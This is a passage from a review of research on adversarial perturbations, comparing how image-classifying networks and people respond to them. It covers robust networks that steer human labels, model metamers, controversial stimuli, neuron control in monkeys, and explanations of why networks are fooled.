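The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no mask, then chose from dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, with no time limit. The table compares changes with an L2 norm of up to 30. The figures for unaltered and noisy pictures come from the study's supplement, published under the title *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

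| Change to the photograph | People's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% wrong |
| Random noise | 13.4% wrong |
| Blend with a photograph of the target animal | No shift towards the target |
| Targeted perturbation, standard network | No shift towards the target |
| Untargeted perturbation, robust network (training budget 3) | About 90% wrong |
| Targeted perturbation, same robust network | 60% chose the target |

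Guessing would produce the target 11% of the time, which is a high baseline because people chose any particular wrong animal only about 1.5% of the time when the photographs were unaltered. They misnamed 11.6% of those photographs, and the errors were spread over eight wrong answers.

The blend is a useful control because it contains real features of the target. Two photographs in the collection typically differ by an L2 distance of about 130, so a blend within the perturbation size limit is roughly 77% original and 23% target. Blending a faint crab into a photograph of a dog did not change people's answers, but a perturbation of the same size from the robust network often made them say "crab".

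The method also worked on other pictures. People chose the target 51% of the time when the starting images were photographs of the same animals from other sources, 55% for assorted photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The noise test resembles the experiments with fooling images, but people agreed with this network far more often than they had with AlexNet. The score may have been higher for noise than for photographs because noise contains no animal to compete with the target. However, Gaziv and colleagues found the pictures made from noise unconvincing for some targets, and people had no option to say that they saw nothing.

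The effect on people depended heavily on how the network was trained. With a training budget of 3, people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time once the perturbation reached an L2 norm of about 9. With a budget of 10, the norm had to reach about 11, and a budget of 1 was much less effective. Networks trained against a limit on each pixel also had a weaker effect than those trained against a limit on the total change. A result from one robust network therefore may not hold for another.

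To compare people with networks fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested the perturbations on a second network of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. People needed perturbations about twice as large as this network did to make the same proportion of errors. The gap is far wider for standard networks, because a tiny perturbation causes errors in the second network, while perturbations of any size tested hardly affect people.

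### How small the perturbations are

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small, and the arithmetic shows what that means. Their pictures have 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the same amount c, the L2 norm is:

‖δ‖₂ = c × √150,528 ≈ 388c

An L2 norm of 30 therefore corresponds to a change of 0.077 in every value, or about 20 levels out of 255. The table converts other norms the same way, assuming all the pictures have this resolution.

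| Change to every value | L2 norm | Where this size appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 3 | Smallest budget in the Google team's side-by-side comparisons; training budget of the most effective robust network |
| 2.55 levels (1%) | 4 | Limit in the "crocodile conjecture" |
| 8 levels | 12 | A common limit for attacks on networks |
| 16 levels | 24 | Largest budget in the side-by-side comparisons |
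| 20 levels | 30 | Gaziv and colleagues' main results |
| 32 levels | 49 | Altered cats and dogs shown at a glance |
| 85 levels | 130 | Typical distance between two photographs |

This experiment does not refute Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture that no tiny change could make people call bananas a crocodile. The main results involve changes about eight times larger than the conjecture's limit, and even the first modest effects appear at an L2 norm of 9, more than twice that limit.

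An average of 20 levels also understates how visible the change can be, because an L2 budget does not require the change to be even. The same budget allows every value in a patch of 69 by 69 pixels to change by a quarter of the full range, with the rest of the picture untouched. Such a patch covers about a tenth of the picture, enough for an eye or a claw. Random noise of the same L2 size spreads over the whole picture, and the eye largely averages it out. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their limit because people tolerate that much random noise, but this tolerance is weak evidence of how visible an organised pattern would be.

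### Fooled, or right about the new picture

Gaziv and colleagues describe the effect as "wormholes" in human perception, short routes from one category to a very different one. They reason that if robust networks have these weaknesses and predict people's responses well, people must have them too. Alternatively, the perturbed picture may contain enough of a crab that "crab" describes it correctly.

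The results on viewing time favour the alternative. In a follow-up at an L2 norm of 20, the effect persisted with longer displays of up to 800 milliseconds, whereas people with no time limit usually recovered the original label of the altered cats and dogs. But 800 milliseconds is still short, and nobody reports asking people to study these pictures without a time limit and describe everything they saw. Some might have described a dog painted to look like a crab, an answer the nine buttons did not allow.

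People also seem able to see more than one animal in such a picture. When the program targeted two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, people often divided their answers between them. On visual inspection, the perturbation appeared to merge features of both animals instead of putting them side by side.

*L-WISE* (2024) also provides evidence that changes made by robust networks carry useful information about a category. To help people learn unfamiliar categories, a robust network altered training pictures in the direction of their correct class and selected easier pictures for the start of training. On the final test, these learners beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than that of people who learned in the ordinary way. If the ordinary group scored 20 percentage points above chance, the assisted group would score about 27 to 34 points above it. Selecting easier pictures may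 account for part of the gain, but changes that only exploited a flaw in human vision would be unlikely to help people learn.

For the largest perturbations, changed image content seems to explain human errors better than a flaw in human vision does. Still, the network found which visible changes would matter to people without having seen any data on human errors. Neither a standard network nor a simple blend could do that within the same limit on perturbation size.

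### When an attacked image no longer fits its label

If a perturbation changes what a picture shows, a network should not be marked wrong for giving the new label. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Their best network correctly labelled 73.71% of the test pictures under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with changes limited to 8/255 per value. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), it still ranked first on the public leaderboard RobustBench.

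Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 perturbed pictures that the network had misclassified. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They divided the rest into "deceptive" pictures, for which most people made the same error as the network, and "ambiguous" pictures, which had no clear object.

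| Attacked pictures that defeated the network | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: the original object is still recognisable | 1,902 | 72% |
| Ambiguous: no clear object | about 443 | 17% |
| Deceptive: people see the network's wrong answer | about 284 | 11% |

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the 727 ambiguous and deceptive pictures are invalid tests because no classifier with human-like vision could get them all right. A perfect score on the benchmark would therefore be a sign that something is wrong. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training create invalid pictures too. If so, adversarial training would sometimes teach a network to keep labeling a picture "horse" when it no longer shows a horse.

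The argument about invalid tests is persuasive, but it does not explain most of the network's errors. People averaged about 64% correct on the 2,629 pictures. If they would have named all the others correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, 17 percentage points above the network's. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network to 79.49% and people to 96.46%, so the gap is still 17 points. Both scores rise because the researchers removed pictures that the network had failed on and people had mostly failed on.

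The study probably also overstates how many human errors the attacks caused. People scored only about 25% higher on the clean versions of the same pictures, so they must have misnamed at least a tenth of the clean ones. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The three labellers were also on the research team and knew what the study was about.

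### Steering neurons in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys can show whether robust networks also identify features that matter to the brain. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last main stage of the pathway by which monkeys recognise objects. Each experiment took two days:

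1. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites in a macaque's IT to ordinary photographs.
2. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses and calculated perturbations for new photographs. Each perturbation should raise the activity of chosen sites and leave the others alone.
3. On the second day, they showed the monkey the new photographs with and without the perturbations.

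In one example, a site that fired 54 to 294 times a second for ordinary pictures averaged 514 for the altered ones, while nearby sites changed little. In other experiments, which targeted combinations of sites, the intended change averaged 2.7 times the normal variation in the sites' responses, about two and a half times the unintended change. The network predicted fairly well which combinations would be easiest to control, but overestimated how much control was possible.

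The researchers could barely see the perturbations, which differed for every photograph. The network predicted that no single pattern would work on all the photographs. However, the experiments measured neural activity, not perception, and a large change in activity at a few sites may not alter what a monkey perceives.

They also leave open whether a standard network would have done as well. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, made that comparison in areas of IT that respond to faces. A standard ResNet-50 and a robust version predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to make series of pictures meant to raise or lower a site's activity in 11 steps. In one monkey, predicted and measured activity correlated at 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47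 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network's pictures emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

Each of these averages comes from only five sites, but later work is consistent with them. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes tests of ten networks using recordings from five macaques, in which adversarially trained networks of two different designs controlled neurons most consistently. Prince and colleagues followed with a larger evaluation in 2026, which Reznik and colleagues cite as evidence that adversarially trained networks control neurons more strongly than standard ones.

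Two networks can predict a neuron equally well but differ greatly in how well they control it. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain this with linear regression in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Suppose that a neuron responds only to a contour, and that in natural photographs fine texture varies a tenth as much as contours do. A fitted model that wrongly gives texture three times the weight of the contour would still correlate at 0.96 with the neuron, because texture hardly varies. But a program that uses the model to drive the neuron would mostly change the texture, and the neuron's response would rise only about a third as much as it could with an image change of the same size.

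The same reasoning may explain why standard networks can match people on ordinary photographs but produce perturbations that mean little to people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) examined networks fitted to predict activity in human visual areas. Standard networks that predicted equally well were sensitive to almost unrelated perturbations, while the perturbations that affected robust networks overlapped more. Robust networks might still agree with one another without agreeing with people, because adversarial training might produce the same error in all of them.

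### Agreement on unaltered pictures

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found just such a pattern of agreement among robust networks without a closer match to the brain. Their measure extends signal detection theory to two observers. For a choice such as animals against boats, it works as follows:

1. Take one observer's activity for each picture, from either a monkey's neurons or a late layer of a network, and reduce it to 25 dimensions.
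2. Find the direction that best separates animals from boats.
3. Record how far each picture lies along this direction. The result is the picture's decision variable, which corresponds to the amount of evidence for one answer over the other.
4. Do the same for the second observer, and correlate the two sets of values within each class.

A high correlation means that the animals that look most boat-like to one observer also look most boat-like to the other. A preference for saying "boat" doesn't affect the measure, because it uses the evidence and not the final answers.

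Noise lowers any such correlation, so the researchers split each observer's neurons or network units into halves and computed:

ρ = r_cross / r_self

r_cross is the average correlation between halves from different observers, and r_self is the average correlation between halves of the same observer. If the halves agree with each other at 0.7 but correlate at only 0.2 across observers, the corrected value is 0.29.

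| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 standard networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 robust networks | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks much more like each other but no more like the monkeys. The sample was small, with only two monkeys and 100 neurons from each, recorded in IT and an earlier area called V4 and taken from an existing public dataset. The monkeys viewed the pictures passively, so the decision variables show how one could best read out their neural activity, not how they would have chosen. These problems affect both standard and robust networks, so they are unlikely to hide a large advantage for the robust ones.

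This result is compatible with the experiments on control. Those experiments test which small changes to a picture matter most, whereas decision-variable correlation compares how observers rank thousands of different pictures. A network might correctly treat a picture with added claws as more crab-like and still differ from a monkey on which of two animals looks more like a boat. The choice of networks may matter too. Qian and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, whose ImageNet networks generally resist changes limited per pixel, and Gaziv and colleagues had found such networks less effective at changing what people see. The robust networks that did no better than chance in Reznik and colleagues' study had the same kind of training.

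Studies that only test how well networks predict brain responses give mixed results. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that robust networks predict neurons in the macaque's first visual area better than standard ones do. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compared many networks and found that robustness to attack was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well they matched neurons on naturalistic images. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP matches human brain scans better after adversarial training. But in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI*, networks predicted brain scans less accurately after adversarial training. The effect probably depends on the brain area, the type of recording and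 the pictures.

Adversarial training does not necessarily make a network ignore the same changes to an image that people ignore. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people could readily classify the images that most strongly activated the output units of a robust ResNet50. But when the researchers changed photographs as much as possible while keeping the network's response the same, neither people nor other networks reliably recognised them.

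### Whether human-like networks are more robust

If robustness came from seeing as people do, networks that resemble people in other ways should resist attacks better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this on 118 networks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took each network's scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, which compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and also measures performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. They then attacked the networks with very small changes, limited to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 level per value, because larger ones would have reduced many networks to near-zero accuracy.

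| Average score on | Most variation in robustness it explained |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 13% |
| Human behaviour | 7.1%, at the smallest budget only |
| Performance tasks | 27%, at the two smaller budgets only |

Explaining 13% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, so how brain-like a network is only weakly predicts how well it will withstand an attack. Scores on many of the individual behavioural tests even correlated negatively with robustness at the larger perturbation budgets.

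The clearest exceptions concerned texture and shape. Robust networks tended to predict early visual areas' responses to textures well, and to classify by shape when shape and texture conflicted. The 106 tests at three budgets give 318 correlations, some of which would look strong by chance. But chance correlations would not be expected to cluster in one topic, and the result agrees with the contours and fur in the monkey experiments. A comparison across existing networks cannot show whether reliance on shape makes a network robust or robustness makes it rely on shape. Researchers would need to train networks to use shape without adversarial training, then test whether they resist attacks better.

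## Images built to separate networks from people

A network can match people on thousands of photographs and still recognise things differently. If owners took most of the pet photographs in a collection with their phones, and professionals photographed the wild animals with better cameras, a network could separate the two groups by the traces each kind of camera leaves. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) use this example in *Controversial Stimuli* to explain why accuracy is weak evidence that a network recognises things as people do. The network would give the same answers as people throughout the collection, although people never use the camera traces.

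Two accurate networks also can't disagree on many pictures. If each labels 98% of test pictures correctly, both must be right on at least 96% of them, so the test pictures reveal little about which network is more like a person. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) notes that networks are so flexible that very different ones can seem equally consistent with the data, and announces a review of ways around the problem.

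*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same basic design but different training. One, for example, had learned to identify people in photographs, and another to work out the shape, pose and lighting behind computer-generated faces. Across three experiments, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two looked. With random computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network predicted the arrangements significantly better than any other. The researchers then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks' predictions conflicted. On these pairs, two of the networks trained on computer-generated faces did worse than the other four. Even the best networks fell further below the noise ceiling, so the random faces had overstated how closely all six matched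 people's judgments.

Random faces hide such differences partly because two faces with different bone structure usually differ in colour and fine texture too. A network that measures only texture can therefore rank pairs of faces by similarity much as people do.

Researchers can find disagreements in existing photographs, as they did for the CLIP-blind pairs, but they can find sharper ones by making new images. They can make images that a network cannot tell apart but people can, or images that two networks confidently label differently.

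### Images that a network cannot tell apart

To recognise a dog in any pose, a network has to discard some information about pose. A change that leaves the network's response the same is called an invariance. For example, a network stage that recorded only a picture's average colour would respond identically to a photograph of a beach and to the same pixels shuffled.

A model metamer is an image synthesised to produce nearly the same activations in a network as another image. The name comes from colour science, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye has only three kinds of colour sensor. If a network has the same invariances as people, people should recognise its metamers.

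Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this by starting from random noise and changing it to minimise:

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A is the list of activations that a photograph produces at one stage of the network, and A′ is the list for the new image. The program took 24,000 small gradient steps for each metamer. The formula doesn't make the image look like the photograph or unlike it, so the image can vary in any way that doesn't change the activations at that stage.

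Each stage computes its output from the stages before it, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later one and get the same label, though they can still differ at earlier stages. Feather and colleagues made separate metamers for stages throughout each network. In ResNet50, the stages were the first convolution, the four main blocks, the averaging step after them and the final label scores. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of random pairs of images matched each other.

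The experiment used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, clocks and ovens. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask for another 300, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Each participant saw only one version of each picture, either the photograph or a metamer from one network stage. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. People named about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly in a laboratory version of the task, and at least as many online, so the short display alone did not make the task hard.

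Metamers from early stages usually looked almost the same as the photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to guessing at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened in all ten standard networks tested, including two versions of CLIP. People's errors on late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern, so the images did not consistently look like some other object.

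These images are stronger evidence of a difference between networks and people than the noise-like pictures in Zhang and colleagues' scanner experiment, which shared little with a photograph except AlexNet's label. A late-stage metamer matches the photograph's whole pattern of activations at that stage, so the error cannot come only from a final step that uses a few features, and the network must already have lost information that people rely on.

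Networks trained without labels, by learning to treat different crops of one picture as alike, also had late-stage metamers that people could not recognise. Training networks on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers easier to recognise.

A failure on this test is more informative than a pass. A program that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, but it could not recognise anything.

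### How much adversarial training helps

Standard adversarial examples show that a network can be sensitive to changes that people ignore, and unrecognisable metamers show that it can also be insensitive to changes that people notice. Adversarial training targets the first fault and was not guaranteed to reduce the second.

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks, and people recognised each one's metamers better than those of a standard network. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Metamers from the late stages of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, even though people had only 16 options to choose from.

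Across 25 adversarially trained networks, however, the correlation between robustness and how recognisable the metamers were was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet also resisted attacks equally well but differed in their metamers. One smoothed its internal picture before shrinking it, which avoids distortions, and the other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often, mainly those from intermediate stages. Adversarial training makes a network's invariances more human-like, but resistance to attack does not seem to be the cause.

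### Invariances peculiar to one network

If people cannot recognise a network's metamer, the network may have an invariance that all networks share and people lack, or one specific to that network. To find out which, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50, and did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 network stages, how well other networks recognised the metamers on average correlated closely with how well people did.

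If all the networks had discarded the same information, one network's metamers would have contained everything the others needed, and the others would have recognised them even when people could not. Their failure to do so suggests that each network discards some information that both people and other networks use. Noise-like images may also disrupt a network for unrelated reasons, so these failures probably overstate how much the networks differ in what they discard.

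Another check is to build a single image that matches several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes a program that does this by switching between networks every few steps. It reports that the method can produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers, where metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable. If the networks all had the same invariances, adding more of them would have made no difference.

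### Images on which two networks disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image synthesised so that two models confidently give it different labels, which means a person can agree with at most one of them. If network A labels the image a 7 and network B labels it a 3, a person who sees a 7 disagrees with B, and a person who sees neither digit disagrees with both.

Ordinary adversarial attacks rely on the assumption that the perturbation left the image's true label unchanged. Researchers don't need this assumption when making a controversial stimulus, because the two networks label the image differently and at least one must be wrong, whatever the image shows.

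Golan and colleagues scored each candidate image x by the weakest part of the disagreement:

c(x) = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability network A gives to the image containing a 7, and so on. A network's probabilities need not add to one, because the researchers let each network detect several digits in an image, or none. If A gives 95% to "7" and 10% to "3", while B gives 90% to "3" and 20% to "7", the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, which is 0.80. The program started from noise and followed the gradient to raise the score. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75.

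They first compared nine models that classify handwritten digits. Most were discriminative (trained only to label images). The best-known generative one, called Analysis by Synthesis, has a separate model of each digit and asks how well each could account for the whole image. A meaningless pattern may contain a feature typical of a 3 and still be a poor match for everything else about a 3. The images differed greatly according to which models the researchers had set against each other:

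| Models in disagreement | What the images looked like to the researchers |
|---|---|
| Two standard discriminative networks | Meaningless patterns |
| A discriminative network and one adversarially trained with an L2 limit | Traces of digits, usually matching the adversarially trained network |
| A discriminative network and a generative model | Almost always a recognisable digit, matching the generative model |

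To test these impressions, 30 people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. They could give every digit a low rating, so nobody had to pick a digit for a meaningless pattern. Analysis by Synthesis predicted the ratings best but was still below the noise ceiling.

Several checks made simpler explanations less likely. Training a discriminative network on pictures of things other than digits did not stop it from finding digits in meaningless images. Giving a discriminative model a separate network for each digit did not help either. Analysis by Synthesis also kept its lead when the search started from real digits instead of noise. But on ordinary digits alone, the discriminative networks predicted people's answers better.

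A second experiment used two sets of small photographs and 60 people, 30 for each set. Each group rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. Of seven models, the best overall was JEM-20, a hybrid of discriminative and generative training. A purely discriminative network of the same design did significantly worse. The comparison is imperfect because JEM-20 also adjusts each image in 20 small steps before labelling it.

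JEM-20's lead also depended on the mixture of images. On the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. On the ordinary photographs, a standard VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet was best. A simple generative model that compares pixels with stored examples came second for digits but last for photographs.

In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says he now thinks that generative computations matter for perceiving things as well as imagining them. He adds that the researchers usually find all their models are wrong. The face experiments by Guo and colleagues only partly support his view. The network that inferred the causes of a face's appearance predicted people's judgments well in both experiments with computer-generated faces. But a network that had learned to reconstruct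 such faces was among the two worst on controversial front views, and a discriminative network trained to identify real people was the best of the six on random photorealistic faces. Generative training may help, but the results clearly also depend on what a network learns to generate and from which pictures.

### Robust networks and the boundaries between categories

When Golan and colleagues designed images to make two adversarially trained networks disagree, people often could not recognise the images. Such an image reveals an error, but it doesn't show whether a network distinguishes dogs from lions the way people do. Classifiers learn to tell kinds of objects apart but don't learn to recognise when a pattern is meaningless.

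Reznik and colleagues therefore limited their search to pictures that an image generator could produce. The generator, BigGAN, had learned from ImageNet. For each image, the procedure was:

1. Choose two robust networks and a different label for each, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Give BigGAN 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two labels, which it turns into a picture. Make 22 such pictures.
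3. Score each picture x by L = −log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(race car | x), where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities.
4. Move the numbers and the mixture towards those that gave the lowest scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The score L is low only when both networks assign high probability to their own labels. L is about 0.2 if each gives its label 90%, but about 2.3 if one gives 99% and the other 10%. The search needs only the networks' probabilities, not their gradients, so it would also work on a commercial classifier that returns its probabilities.

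The researchers used eight labels, four for animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four for vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). Four networks can be paired in six ways, and each pair can be assigned two different labels in 56 ways. The researchers kept three images for each combination, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgments. Participants had no time limit. They chose between the two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

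The table shows how often each network matched an individual person's choice on the 504 images that targeted it.

| Network | Match with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3–55.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7–54.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3–53.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 44.5–52.4% |

The majority choice of nine people who saw an image matched the tenth person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks did no better on the clearest images. When all ten people agreed, the networks matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority of the other people matched about 93%. A measure that also counted confidence showed a weak positive relationship between people and the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L.

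### Whether targeting forces the result

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. Each image compared two of the four networks, which labeled it differently, and people had to choose one of those two labels. Every choice therefore matched exactly one of the two networks, so the four networks' scores had to average about 50% whatever people saw. That average doesn't measure how human-like the networks are.

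The individual scores could still differ. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences followed one of the four networks, with enough random variation to reproduce the disagreement among real people. On the images that targeted it, that network matched the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, so the other three must have averaged about 38%. No network stood out in the real data, so none of the four has category boundaries close to people's.

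Images that targeted other networks give a fairer measure of how much a network differs from people. On those images, the same four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the images. These matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. This gap of 14 percentage points is much smaller than the gap for targeted networks, but too large to come from chance.

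The 17 networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. If they had all drawn the same wrong boundaries, they should have agreed more. The low agreement fits the evidence from metamers that many errors are specific to one network. However, the images had been selected to make robust networks disagree, and several of the 17 have designs similar to the original four, so the selection caused some of the disagreement.

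Within this group, the networks that resisted attacks best did not match people any better than the others. All were trained to resist changes limited per pixel, so the results may not hold for networks trained with an L2 limit, such as those Gaziv and colleagues used.

### Searching for the same flaws in a person

Nobody has run such a search on a person, so each of us may also fail on images made to exploit our own visual system, a possibility Kriegeskorte raised in 2015. A full run of the BigGAN search tests up to 11,000 pictures to make a single image. A person who judged one every two seconds would need about six hours, and would give a single uncertain answer each time instead of an exact probability. Metamers for a person would be even harder to make, because making one requires the activations inside the visual system and their gradients.

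Feather and colleagues doubt that people have many such peculiarities. They argue mainly that changes to training and design reduced them in networks, so a system can recognise objects without them. That doesn't show that human brains lack them. Comparing individual people with networks that the images were not built to target gives better evidence, because nobody had searched for the weaknesses of either. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people.

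A limited search for such images using people's responses is already possible. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) started with a photograph and altered it step by step in 18 directions, using each participant's answers to decide how large the next change should be. Participants said which of two pictures was the same as a third. This measured how far a picture can change in each direction before a person notices. Participants were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to those based on its later ones.

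The person's answers determined where the limit lay, but the directions came from an adversarially trained ResNet50. The search could therefore miss a human weakness that this network does not represent. The search also measured whether two pictures look the same, and people could see that an image differs from the original and still name it correctly.

### Digits that divide people

Another approach is to train a network to imitate one person and then use it to search for images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, did this after collecting digits on which people disagree. They made some of these digits by searching for images to which one network gave equal probabilities for two labels, such as "3" and "5". For others, they searched for images that two networks labelled differently, as Golan and colleagues had done.

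A search with no further limits tends to produce noise that people name almost at random. Wei and colleagues therefore used a diffusion model trained on real handwriting. This kind of image generator turns noise into pictures step by step. They also asked another group of people whether early images looked like digits at all, and trained a network on the answers to help keep later images legible.

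The resulting collection, variMNIST, has answers from 246 participants about just under 20,000 images (the paper gives both 19,943 and 19,952). People could choose any digit from 0 to 9 and had no time limit. For roughly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two digits the researchers had intended. Images between 1 and 7, 1 and 2, or 4 and 9 were the most likely to divide people, while those between 7 and 8 rarely did. One would expect this if the images contain real features of both digits, since a 4 with a nearly closed top looks like a 9.

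The researchers counted an image as dividing people if at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits and each of these digits got at least 10%. But each image had only about six answers, so an image could qualify because a single person disagreed with the rest or pressed the wrong key. The number of qualifying images is therefore a poor guide to how many are truly ambiguous.

People also agreed with some networks more than others. When two networks labeled an image differently, people chose the label given by VGG or by the brain-inspired CORnet nearly 60% of the time. The figure was about 30% for a vision transformer and for a simple network without convolutions, and about 20% for a classifier that computes only weighted sums of the pixels.

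Being near a network's boundary did not by itself predict how much people would disagree about an image. The correlation between VGG's uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08 before any further training, and 0.74 after VGG was trained on the whole group's answers. The first figure may be low partly because the researchers had selected images that were close to some network's boundary, or on which two networks confidently gave different answers.

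They then trained a separate copy of the network on each participant's answers. These copies predicted their participants' choices about 5 percentage points more accurately than the group's network did, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people. In a smaller experiment with natural images in nine categories, accuracy improved by about 2 points. People therefore differ in ways that are partly consistent from image to image.

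For the steering experiment, Wei and colleagues brought 18 people into the laboratory and arranged them in 18 pairs, with each person in two pairs. Everyone first labelled about 500 digits. The researchers trained a network for each person on these answers, then made about 180 new images for each pair. One person's network might label an image "4" and the other's "9", and the researchers hoped the two people would do the same.

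With the new images, the two people each chose a different one of the two intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than with the original collection. When they did, the share of cases in which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12%. Both increases were statistically reliable. The networks had therefore learned something about which person would give which answer, but they could not make most pairs of people disagree.

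It is unclear whether the images changed what people saw or whether the answers only reflected response bias, such as one person's habit of answering "9" whenever a digit could be a 4 or a 9. Comparing the original and altered digits side by side could show which explanation is right.

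## Why networks make errors that people do not

Most explanations for why a tiny perturbation changes a network's answer come from researchers who study networks and treat people only as the standard that networks fail to meet. But these explanations also imply different things about human vision. If perturbations work through patterns that predict the label, people may have learned some of the same patterns, but if they work through an accident in how one network stores information, people should be unaffected.

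### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blame networks for being so linear that tiny changes to many inputs add up. With 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and a change of 0.01 to each input in the worst direction, the score shifts by:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03. The attack therefore shifts the score about 30 times as much as random changes do, and its advantage grows with the number of inputs.

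Researchers had earlier guessed that extreme nonlinearity caused these errors. To test whether the cause was instead that networks behave too linearly, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked them with a single step along the sign of the gradient, which is the best possible attack on a purely linear model. When each pixel could change by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits that people could still read easily. Training on such attacks reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it above 86%.

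The linear account also helps explain transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network fools another. A perturbation works on any network whose weights point in roughly the same direction, and networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a classifier designed to respond only near familiar examples. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linear behaviour explains much of the transfer, but not all of it.

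Later work found problems with this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of the regions in which a network is linear. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image, but small effects could still add up if the network slopes in roughly the same direction in each region. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that the account does not easily explain why attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one. It also describes a rival explanation from Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), that the boundary between two classes can tilt along directions in which photographs hardly vary, until it lies very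 close to the photographs.

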